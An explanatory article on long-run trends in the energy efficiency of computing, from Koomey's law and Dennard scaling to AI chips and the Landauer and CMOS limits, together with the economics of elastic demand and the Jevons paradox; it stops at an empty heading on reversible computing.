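# Long-run trends in computing efficiency and the demand for computation

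## What do computing efficiency and elastic demand mean?

Computing efficiency is the amount of computation, or of useful results, that a machine delivers for a given amount of electricity or money. It has risen by many orders of magnitude since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and people's use of computation has grown enormously too. How much efficiency gains increase use depends on how buyers respond when computation gets cheaper. They may do the same work and keep the savings, or they may buy so much more that their total spending rises. Economists call demand elastic in the second case. Whether demand is elastic matters for any forecast of how much electricity computers will use or how much companies will spend on artificial intelligence (AI).

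### Units of computation

A computation is anything a machine does by rule to turn one set of symbols into another, from adding two numbers to drafting a letter. Three common units for counting computation are instructions, FLOPs and tokens. An instruction is a single command to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that scientific programs and AI models mostly use, which can hold very large and very small values. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Companies that sell access to language models count and price both input and output in tokens.

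These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate, so counts in different units can't be meaningfully added. One instruction on a modern processor may carry out many FLOP or none. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two FLOP per token for each active parameter (parameters are the numbers set during training, and the active ones are those used to process a given token). A token from a model with a trillion active parameters therefore takes about a hundred times as much arithmetic as a token from a model with ten billion.

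Even FLOP differ from one another. The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large system of equations with high-precision numbers. In June 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine took first place from El Capitan in the United States, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). A companion list, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), scores the same machines on a problem in which memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. A third test, HPL-MxP, lets machines do much of the work with shorter, less precise numbers, as AI programs do. Its scores here come from the trade news site IT-Online. The figures below are in petaflop/s, or thousands of trillions of FLOP per second.

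| Test | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack (high precision) | 2,198 | 1,809 |
| HPCG (limited by memory) | 22.00 | 17.41 |
| HPL-MxP (mixed precision) | 7,920 | 16,700 |

LineShine and El Capitan both run HPCG at only about 1 per cent of their Linpack speed. LineShine is about a fifth faster on Linpack, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast in mixed precision. Experts told Reuters that the Linpack result does not make LineShine the fastest computer for AI work, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. So there is no single figure for how much computation a machine can do, even in FLOP. A good is fungible if any unit of it serves a buyer as well as any other. These scores suggest that computation is only partly fungible.

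### Three kinds of efficiency

The energy efficiency of computing is the number of computations performed per joule. The French supercomputer ROMEO-2025 reached 70.9 gigaflops per watt, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025). A watt is one joule per second, so this is 70.9 billion FLOP per joule, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> per kilowatt-hour.

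Computations per dollar depends on the cost of chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, so it can change independently of energy efficiency. An old server bought for its scrap value may compute cheaply where power is cheap, even if it wastes a lot of electricity.

The results a program gets per computation depend on its algorithm, the procedure it follows. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that reads from the top needs half a million comparisons on average. A program that repeatedly checks the middle name and discards the half of the list that cannot contain the target needs at most twenty. With the same chip and the same work per comparison, the second program needs 25,000 times fewer comparisons. The AI equivalent is a model that reaches a given test score with less computation than its predecessor.

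Gains from better hardware and better algorithms multiply. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation, running on a chip with twice the energy efficiency, gives twenty times as many results per joule. It is easy to count the hardware gain twice, because the price of a fixed level of AI performance already reflects both kinds of improvement.

Companies also often report power usage effectiveness, which is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. Large cloud data centres come close to 1.1, according to Sharma (2024) in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*. The ratio does not measure computation. Sharma points out that a data centre with a perfect score of 1.0 could be running idle servers.

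### Price elasticity of demand

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on cryptocurrency mining, Hull and Sattath (2026) write it in the standard way:

ε = −(P / Q) × (dQ / dP)

Here P is the price, Q is the quantity that buyers want at that price, and dQ/dP is the change in quantity for a very small change in price. Quantity rises when price falls, so the minus sign makes ε positive. Demand is elastic where ε is above 1 and inelastic where it is below 1. A price cut of 1 per cent reduces spending on the old quantity by about 1 per cent, and the extra purchases add about ε per cent, so total spending (P times Q) rises only if ε is above 1.

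The simplest case is a demand curve with the same elasticity at every price, Q = k × P<sup>−ε</sup>, where k is a constant. Spending is then k × P<sup>1−ε</sup>. If the price halves, quantity grows by a factor of 2<sup>ε</sup> and spending changes by a factor of 2<sup>ε−1</sup>.

| Elasticity | Quantity after the price halves | Spending after the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
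| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |

Computing prices have halved many times, and the effect of elasticity on spending compounds with each halving. After ten halvings (roughly a thousandfold fall), spending drops to one thirty-second of its original level if elasticity is 0.5, but rises thirty-two-fold if elasticity is 1.5.

Elasticity need not stay constant over such a range. On a straight demand curve, it differs at every point. Hull and Sattath use the line Q = 1 + 3(1 − P), which has an elasticity of 3 at a price of 1 but only 0.6 at half that price. Demand goes from elastic to inelastic even though buyers' preferences haven't changed. An elasticity estimated at today's prices may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour at prices a hundred times lower.

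The cloud industry, which rents out computers over the internet, uses "elasticity" to mean something else. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, lists "rapid elasticity" as one of the cloud's five essential characteristics, meaning that customers can take on and release capacity quickly, in some cases automatically, as their needs change. This is unrelated to how buyers respond to price. An online shop might use the cloud's elasticity to rent a thousand extra servers for its busiest day, yet its demand is inelastic if it would still rent them all at double the price.

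### Jevons, rebound and backfire

The idea that saving a resource can increase its use is much older than computing. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption. He started from the fact that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the average amount burnt in each. If blast furnaces need less coal for the iron they yield, profits rise and new capital enters the trade. The price of pig-iron then falls, demand grows, and eventually the additional furnaces more than make up for the coal saved in each one. Where this did not happen within an industry, Jevons expected that industry's progress to stimulate others that also burnt coal.

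The book supports the argument with figures. Early atmospheric engines raised 5.59 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal, and in less than a century the best engines were raising 80 million. In Scotland, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, while the total consumption of coal in ironmaking rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Thomas Savery's even earlier engine also supports the argument, because it burnt coal so wastefully that it never came into general use and so consumed hardly any.

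Economists have since measured this effect as rebound, the part of an expected saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient design should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if people's responses to the lower running cost add 1 back, the rebound is 10 per cent. When rebound exceeds 100 per cent, total energy use is higher than it was before the improvement, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

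Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, derive the link between the rebound effect and elasticity. Energy use equals the amount of service delivered, such as kilometres driven, divided by energy efficiency. A small gain in efficiency cuts the energy cost of the service by the same percentage, so people use more of it. If the elasticity of driving with respect to fuel cost is 0.1, a 10 per cent improvement in fuel economy reduces petrol use by about 9 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, petrol use rises. If electricity were the only cost of a computation, doubling the computations per joule would halve the price, and total electricity use would change by a factor of 0.71, 1 or 1.41 for the three elasticities in the table.

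But electricity is only one of the costs, and Dimitropoulos and Sorrell argue that some studies have probably overestimated rebound by neglecting the others, especially capital costs. The correction can be large. Suppose that electricity makes up a fifth of the price of a computation, and that a new chip doubles computations per joule while all other costs per computation stay the same. The price falls by 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers take about 17 per cent more computation and electricity use falls by about 41 per cent, so there is no backfire even though demand is elastic. If the chip also halves the other costs, the price halves, buyers take 2.83 times as much computation, and electricity use rises by 41 per cent. Whether more efficient chips save electricity thus depends on computations per dollar as well as computations per joule.

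All of this concerns direct rebound, the extra use of a service that has become cheaper. There are also indirect effects, as when a household saves money on heating and spends it on a holiday abroad, and economy-wide effects, in which cheaper energy services lower other prices and speed up growth. Both are much harder to measure. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that existing research gave little support to the backfire hypothesis, but they thought economy-wide effects were poorly understood, especially where efficiency leads to further innovation. It is uncertain how far their conclusion applies to computers. Most estimates of rebound come from private cars, according to Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, and many household wants have a ceiling. For example, rebound from better heating should decline rapidly once a room is warmer than 22°C. There is no equally obvious limit to how much computation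 people want.

### Movements along the demand curve and shifts of it

Jevons's Scottish figures do not prove that demand for iron was elastic, because a growing industrial economy might have wanted far more iron at any given price. A demand curve shows how quantity depends on price while everything else stays the same. A change in price moves buyers along the curve, while a change in incomes, tastes, population, expectations or the prices of related goods shifts the whole curve, so that people buy a different quantity at every price.

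OpenStax's textbook chapter *3.2 Shifts in Demand and Supply for Goods and Services* illustrates this with cars. Buyers take 17 million cars at $22,000 each and 18 million at $20,000. Then incomes rise, and at $20,000 they take 20 million. An analyst who saw only the first and last of these points would see the price fall by 9 per cent, sales rise by 18 per cent, and total spending rise from $374 billion to $400 billion, and would conclude that demand is elastic, with an elasticity of about 1.7. Along the original demand curve, however, spending would have fallen to $360 billion, and the elasticity is only about 0.6, because higher incomes account for 2 million of the 3 million extra sales.

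This mistake is easy to make with computing, because much else changed while prices fell. Google's data centres used 3.7 times as much electricity in 2022 as in 2016, and the world's data centres 2.5 times as much, despite long efforts to make them more efficient. Sharma offers the Jevons paradox as one explanation. The figures are consistent with it, but also with inelastic demand and a demand curve that shifted outwards quickly as more people came online and new services appeared. Sharma's model can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it assumes that cloud companies put their revenue into expansion, and in its equations higher efficiency always makes energy use grow faster.

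New uses are the hardest to classify. Jevons described the steam-plough as hanging "upon the verge of commercial possibility" because farmers knew about it and cheaper power would make it profitable. When a lower price makes a known use affordable, buyers move along the demand curve. An unforeseen invention or a better product shifts the curve. In computing the two are hard to separate, since cheap machines let people try out ideas that later become new uses. An elasticity estimated over a year or two will miss most of this, while a comparison across decades will include it along with population growth, rising incomes and other changes. The short-run figure is better for predicting how customers will respond to next year's cloud prices, but it is probably too low for estimating how half a century of cheaper computation affects demand.

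## How fast has the energy efficiency of computing improved?

From the first electronic computers until about 2000, the energy efficiency of computing doubled roughly every year and a half. Most studies find that it has doubled every two to three years since then. By some estimates, AI chips have improved faster, partly because they now calculate with numbers that have fewer bits.

### Koomey's law and its revision

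Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) published the best-known measurement of the trend in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*. For each computer, they divided the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. They took most of the performance figures from a history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus and added 40 more machines. They included only computers with measured power use at full load.

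The sample starts with ENIAC, the vacuum-tube computer that the US War Department announced in February 1946, and ends with the desktops, laptops and servers of 2009. Over those 63 years, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, which is 40 doublings, or a gain of about a trillionfold. For personal computers alone, they doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009.

The energy efficiency of computing was already improving quickly before the microchip. From 1946 to 1958, when nearly all computers used vacuum tubes, it doubled every 1.35 years. Heat made tubes fail, so designers had reason to cut power, and the smaller tubes and lower currents that made machines faster also made them more efficient. Efficiency rose even faster while transistors were replacing tubes. Between 1959 and 1961, the most efficient computers on the market did about a hundred times as many computations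 per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Progress then slowed until manufacturers learned to put many transistors on one chip.

The magazine *Technology Review* called the trend "Koomey's law", as Koomey noted in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*. Five years later, he and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD revised it by separately analyzing the years after 2000 in the 2011 data. Energy efficiency doubled every 2.6 years in that period, as Koomey explained in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*.

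A doubling time of 1.57 years gives an 83-fold gain in efficiency over a decade, while 2.6 years gives a 14-fold gain. (Rounding the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years gives about 100-fold and 16-fold.) Over two decades, the gains are nearly 7,000-fold and about 200-fold.

A slowdown of this size is easy to miss in a line fitted to six decades of data. By 2009, efficiency was a little over two doublings below the earlier trend, out of 40 in total. That is a factor of about five on a chart that spans a factor of a trillion, and computers from the same year already differed by a factor of two or three. The revised figure also rests on less data, because the original sample has more than a few machines in only four of the years after 2000. AMD's own figures for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the revised line. AMD has an interest in the result, but supercomputer records, which it does not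 control, point to a similar rate.

### How smaller transistors saved energy

Two separate trends lay behind the fast years. The better known is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Transistor counts on microprocessors doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006. The popular version, in which computing performance doubles every 18 months, fits the history of personal computers well, but Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never said it. They also cite the view that the law was partly self-fulfilling, because engineers used it as a target.

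More transistors on a chip do not by themselves save energy. The saving came from Dennard scaling, which takes its name from Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who described it with colleagues in 1974. The energy a transistor needs for one switch is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage:

E ∝ C × V<sup>2</sup>

Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every length to 0.7 times its old value. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its old value. If engineers cut the voltage by the same factor, the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third, of what it was. The smaller transistors can switch about 1.4 times as often, so each one draws half as much power as before. Twice as many transistors at half the power give off the same heat per square millimetre,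 so the chip can do about 2.8 times as much work without better cooling.

If a generation takes two years, this arithmetic gives a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Whole computers improved a little more slowly, as one would expect, because power supplies, disk drives and network cards also use electricity and did not necessarily improve as quickly.

The scheme depends on lowering the voltage, which leakage eventually prevented. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. To keep transistors fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold as well. But a transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts cut from the threshold. A cut of 0.3 volts raises it a thousandfold or more. While thresholds were high, leakage was too small to matter. Once it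 became a sizeable part of a chip's power, further voltage cuts increased energy use overall, and supply voltages, which had fallen from five volts, settled near one.

Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000, while many engineers put it a few years later. After that point, shrinking transistors to 0.7 of their linear size reduces the energy per switch only by lowering capacitance, so the energy falls to 0.7 of its old value. At that rate, efficiency would double every two generations, or about every four years. The observed doubling time is 2.6 years, so something other than shrinking must have supplied part of the gain.

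### Parallel work, special-purpose chips and shorter numbers

One source of the improvement was parallelism. Two processor cores running at half speed can do as much as one core at full speed if the work can be split evenly between them. Slower cores can run at a lower voltage, and switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 20 per cent saves 36 per cent of that energy. Manufacturers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and used their extra transistors to add more cores.

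Specialised hardware brought larger gains. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) or AI chip does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which spreads that overhead over many operations. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, compared the most efficient supercomputers with and without such accelerators. Those with accelerators were ten times as energy-efficient, and the gap was still growing. However, programmers find machines that combine both kinds of processor harder to use well.

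The third source was lower precision, meaning fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits halves the data that a chip must move and cuts the circuitry of a multiplier to roughly a quarter. Moving less data matters because in many AI programs, moving a number uses more energy than calculating with it, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025). The US National Academies reported that Bill Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, attributes the past decade's gains in AI chips to better number formats, which went from 32 bits to 4, rather than to smaller transistors.

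### Supercomputers since 2008

The largest study of recent machines is *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* by Prieto, Prieto, Escobar and colleagues (2024). It used 9,682 supercomputer entries from thirty TOP500 lists between 2008 and 2023, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles every 27 months* (2024). The maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years and performance every 1.85 years. If a machine followed both trends, its power use would double about every ten years. By contrast, the performance and efficiency of personal computers before 2009 both doubled every year and a half, so a new PC at full load drew about as much power as an old one.

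The Green500 list ranks the TOP500 machines by Linpack speed per watt. Benhari and colleagues report that the best score rose from 4.5 gigaflops per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, the same rate as in the revised version of Koomey's law.

Then progress at the top nearly stopped. In November 2026 KAIROS, a French machine at the University of Toulouse, led with 73.28 gigaflops per watt, and none of the ten most efficient systems had changed since June (Günsch, *Green500*, 2026). KAIROS had led the list with the same score a year earlier. The top score rose from 65.39 to 73.28 in three years, which corresponds to a doubling time of 18 years. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues had noticed the same stagnation a year before in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025).

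The list is poor evidence that chips have stopped improving. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest TOP500 has ever recorded, so few recent designs have had a chance to set a record. Linpack also requires 64-bit numbers, which AI hardly uses, and some of Nvidia's newer chips are slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the older ones that power KAIROS. Efficiency also tends to fall slightly as a system grows, according to TOP500, and KAIROS draws only 46 kilowatts. Owners enter their machines voluntarily and measure them themselves, and many large technology companies don't take part.

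### AI chips and the effect of lower precision

The usual source for AI chips is the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for leading chips, and its *AI energy use* still gave a rate of roughly 40 per cent a year in late 2026. The 2024 figures, which are for 16-bit arithmetic, put Nvidia's H100 chip at up to 1.4 trillion FLOP per second per watt.

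Epoch AI's efficiency figure for the H100 chip is about twenty times the Green500's figure for a German machine that uses H100s, which is 68 billion operations per second per watt. Most of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts 16-bit operations and the Green500 counts 64-bit ones. Nvidia rates the H100 at about fifteen times as many 16-bit as 64-bit operations per second. The rest arises because the Green500 measures a whole computer at work, while Epoch AI divides a chip's maximum speed by its rated power.

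Data from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how much of the AI trend comes from shorter numbers. The paper divides the rated power of data-centre GPUs by their speed, once at 16 bits for every chip and once at the lowest precision each chip supports. At 16 bits, the energy per operation fell by 31 per cent a year, so efficiency doubled about every 1.9 years. At each chip's lowest precision, the energy fell by 42 per cent a year, so efficiency doubled about every 1.3 years. The move to shorter numbers therefore accounts for about a third of the faster growth rate. Over ten years at these rates, efficiency would rise about 40-fold at 16 bits and about 230-fold at each chip's lowest precision.

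Dally makes the stronger claim that number formats account for nearly all of the improvement. The claims differ partly because Dally starts from 32-bit numbers and so counts the step from 32 to 16 bits, which Zheng and colleagues' comparison leaves out. In direct measurements, *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study of language models small enough to run on local machines, also found that each step down in precision cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5.

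Part of the 16-bit trend reflects a one-time change. Between 2016 and 2020, Nvidia added special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the energy for a trillion operations fell from 14.14 joules to 1.28 over that period, an elevenfold gain. From 2020 to 2024 it fell only to 0.44 joules, which means efficiency doubled every 2.6 years. Two chips are weak evidence for a trend, but without new circuits or shorter numbers, AI hardware seems to have improved at about the same pace as other computing hardware.

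Buyers of AI get the full benefit of lower precision only if their models work as well with the shorter numbers. Many models do, at least when answering requests. A physicist who needs 64-bit accuracy gains nothing from faster 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40 per cent of the power in AI data centres, so doubling their efficiency would cut the electricity needed for a given amount of work by only a fifth if nothing else improved.

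### Peak output and typical use

All these trends describe computers running at full load, which most rarely do. Koomey and colleagues estimate that business servers run near their maximum only 5 to 15 per cent of the time, and desktops and laptops usually less. For such machines, the power they draw while idle matters more than their efficiency at full load.

A server is perfectly power-proportional if its electricity use rises and falls in proportion to its work, so that at 10 per cent load it draws 10 per cent of its maximum power. Real servers still draw about 20 per cent of their rated power when idle, according to Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025*. If power rises linearly with load from there, a server at 10 per cent load draws 28 per cent of its maximum power and is only about a third as efficient as at its peak. With an idle draw of 60 per cent, it would need 64 per cent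 of its maximum power at the same load. Cutting idle power from 60 to 20 per cent therefore more than doubles the efficiency of a lightly used server without changing its peak efficiency.

Gains of this kind made up for some of the slowdown. Koomey and Naffziger found that efficiency in typical use rose faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016. *16 Years of SPEC Power* (2024) found a similar pattern in results from an industry benchmark that runs servers at a series of load levels. Average power per processor socket at full load rose about 2.5 times, from 119 watts in tests up to 2010 to 303 watts in tests since 2022, but at 20 per cent load it rose only about 1.8 times. Since the benchmark sets each load as a share of the server's own maximum, efficiency at 20 per cent load must have improved about 1.4 times as much as efficiency at full load.

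AI chips also use less energy per request when they answer many requests together, because they fetch the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. In *Intelligence per Watt*, cloud chips delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when handling 64 requests at a time as when handling one. A company with plenty of traffic can therefore come much closer to the efficiency on the data sheet than someone running a model only for themselves.

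### Why the doubling time depends on the machines

Koomey's law is a law only in Benhari and colleagues' loose sense of a long-observed trend that is widely adopted as a rough guide. Researchers estimate such a trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of efficiency over time and converting its slope into a doubling time. The result depends on the period, the kind of computation and whether they count every machine or only the best. The Green500 rows below use the best scores from 2013, 2023 and 2026, and the last column applies each row's rate to a ten-year period.

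| Machines | Period | Doubling time (years) | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types (Koomey and colleagues) | 1946–2009 | 1.57 | 83-fold |
| All types, revised (Koomey) | after 2000 | 2.6 | 14-fold |
| Best supercomputers (Prieto and colleagues) | 2008–2023 | 2.29 | 21-fold |
| Green500 leader | 2013–2023 | 2.6 | 15-fold |
| Green500 leader | 2023–2026 | 18 | 1.5-fold |
| GPUs at 16 bits (Zheng and colleagues) | 2016–2024 | 1.9 | 41-fold |
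| GPUs at lowest precision (Zheng and colleagues) | 2016–2024 | 1.3 | 230-fold |

Estimates of the rate of improvement can depend on the choice of chips, even within one organisation's work. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which survives in a copy on Longterm Wiki, found that energy efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for AI GPUs and every 2.7 years for GPUs in general. Doubling every three years gives a tenfold gain in a decade, whereas the 40 per cent annual improvement that Epoch AI reported later gives about a thirtyfold gain.

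The GPU rows are the most relevant for estimating how much electricity today's AI systems will need. The 16-bit figure is safer to project, because developers can reduce the number of bits only so many times. For ordinary servers, a doubling about every two and a half years seems reasonable, with some allowance for better efficiency at low load. None of these rates is safe to extend for decades. In 2011, Koomey and colleagues wrote that they fully expected the historical improvements to continue, but their later analysis showed that the slowdown had already been under way for about ten years.

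## How much further can energy efficiency rise?

Conventional chips could probably become a few hundred times more energy-efficient before their transistors and wires prevent further progress. The best-known physical limit, based on the heat released when a computer erases information, is several million times the efficiency of today's chips. A machine that never erased information could in principle exceed that limit, but prototypes so far have saved little energy.

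### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the limit in 1961. Suppose a circuit resets a one-bit memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before.

1. Before the reset, the cell may be in either of two states. Afterwards it can be in only one.
2. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. The reset therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.
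3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. An amount of heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T. The reset must therefore release at least this much heat:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum for the chip but not for the whole system, because a refrigerator needs energy to pump the heat out. For this reason, *The Reversible Computing Question* (Frank, 2006) uses 300 kelvin for any machine whose waste heat ends up in the Earth's atmosphere.

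Ordinary circuits need far more energy than the Landauer limit to be reliable. Thermal motion can flip a bit, and the chance of a flip falls exponentially as the energy holding the bit in place rises. The physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 lecture *The Computing Machines in the Future* used 80 kT as an example. At that energy, the chance is about 2 in 10<sup>35</sup>, so a billion transistors that each switched ten billion times a second for 30 years would have less than one chance in a million of a single such error. Frank (2005), in *The Future of Computing*, put the reliability limit at roughly 100 kT, about 140 times the Landauer limit. A circuit that dissipates this energy at every switch can't use less and remain reliable.

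### Why one FLOP takes many erasures

The Landauer limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but the efficiency of AI chips is measured in FLOP per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, converts between the two. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Allowing for intermediate steps, Forethought assumes 10 erasures per operation, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule.

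Real chips do much more than this minimum. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit FLOP it completes per clock cycle. Many of them handle control, storage or other number formats, and only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in any one cycle. Each switch also uses about a million times the Landauer limit, according to Thornton (2026) in *RENESIS*.

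Moving data takes even more energy. The arithmetic for a 16-bit FLOP takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from separate memory chips takes about 5. Fetching a single 16-bit number from memory therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. The ratio between the energy of a FLOP and kT ln 2 combines all these uses of energy, so an engineer can't tell from it how much of the gap could be closed.

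### The limit for conventional chips

The H100 and data-movement figures come from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, who estimated each cost separately. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's chips. Their model, for 4-bit arithmetic near room temperature, has one term for transistors and one for wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V<sup>2</sup>

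E is the energy per FLOP, Q the energy per transistor switch and N the number of switches. Each switch also charges at least one wire, with capacitance C per metre, length L and voltage V.

| Quantity | Range in the model |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules |
| Switches and wires per FLOP (N) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> farads per metre |
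| Average wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest energy per switch is about ten times the Landauer limit. The lowest number of switches comes from assuming a bare 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch. The upper figure for capacitance is today's value, which has barely changed in more than a decade. Theory would allow voltages as low as 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues think correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings. They leave out leakage because newer transistor designs have cut it sharply.

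Drawing random values from these ranges, they got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which puts the limit for 16-bit FLOP at 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per joule, 207 times the efficiency of the H100. In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues say efficiency could still rise 50- to 1,000-fold.

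The paper's published range for the wire term matches its inputs only if the voltage is not squared, but the formula requires squaring it. Squaring it makes the best case ten times better. At the midpoints of the ranges, the correction would lower the total energy per FLOP by a factor of less than three, which is within the model's uncertainty.

More importantly, the model's wire lengths cover mainly the arithmetic unit and not the connections to memory, so complete computers will probably fall short of the limit. But the model excludes optical links, analogue circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic, any of which might exceed the limit. Forethought still relied on the estimate in 2025 for its figure of a roughly 200-fold efficiency gain within the current technology.

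### How many years are left?

If efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a limit is:

years left = log<sub>2</sub>(present energy per operation ÷ energy per operation at the limit) × doubling time

The reseller Scan's page *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8* lists a current system whose eight Rubin GPUs together perform 280 petaflop/s in 4-bit arithmetic. The whole system draws about 24 kilowatts, so it performs 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule. The CMOS limit is 400 times higher. Halving Forethought's count to five erasures per 4-bit FLOP puts Landauer's limit at 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule, about 6 million times the Rubin system's efficiency.

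The calculation below uses doubling times of 1.9 years, for GPUs at 16 bits, and 2.6 years, from the revised version of Koomey's law. The shorter doubling time of 1.3 years doesn't apply because it includes the savings from moving to shorter numbers, and this calculation already starts at 4 bits.

| Limit | Doublings left | Years at 1.9 per doubling | Years at 2.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
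| CMOS (Ho and colleagues) | 8.7 | 16 | 23 |
| Landauer, five erasures per FLOP | 22.5 | 43 | 59 |

On these assumptions, conventional chips would reach their limit between about 2043 and 2049. Changing the CMOS estimate by a factor of five shifts the date by four to six years. The remaining gain also depends on the number format. The Rubin system is only about nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, whereas the square rule implies 16 times, so its efficiency could rise about 220-fold at 16 bits, compared with 400-fold at 4 bits. The Landauer dates, around 2069 to 2085, are much less meaningful. A machine that discards 100 kT at every switch would reach its limit about seven doublings earlier, and no known CMOS design would reach even that level of efficiency.

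Past extrapolations of this kind have done badly. In January 2005, Frank extended the trend in transistor switching energy and predicted that it would reach the 100 kT reliability limit in 8 to 15 years and the Landauer limit in 15 to 30. The predicted dates for the reliability limit have passed, but Thornton's figure implies that switches still use thousands of times that much energy. Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Computing*, cite a later estimate that computers would reach the Landauer limit by 2050, but it assumes that efficiency doubles every year and a half.

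### Feynman's factor of a hundred billion

In a 1985 lecture, Feynman imagined transistors made of three or four atoms, with each bit stored in a single atom, and concluded that a switch could use about eleven orders of magnitude less energy than the transistors of the day. In 2011, Koomey and colleagues compared this estimate with their own efficiency trend and found that computers had improved by a factor of about 40,000 since the lecture, which left a remaining improvement of 2.5 million times.

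The comparison overstates how much conventional chips could improve. Feynman put the energy of a 1985 transistor at one billion to ten billion kT or more. Dividing those two figures by 10<sup>11</sup> gives 0.01 kT and 0.1 kT, both below the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT, so only a machine that avoids erasure could achieve the full improvement. With ordinary irreversible gates at 80 kT, the possible gain from those starting points was a factor of about 10 million to 100 million. Feynman thought that was plenty, and expected engineers to use irreversible gates "for a very long time and perhaps forever".

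### Reversible computing

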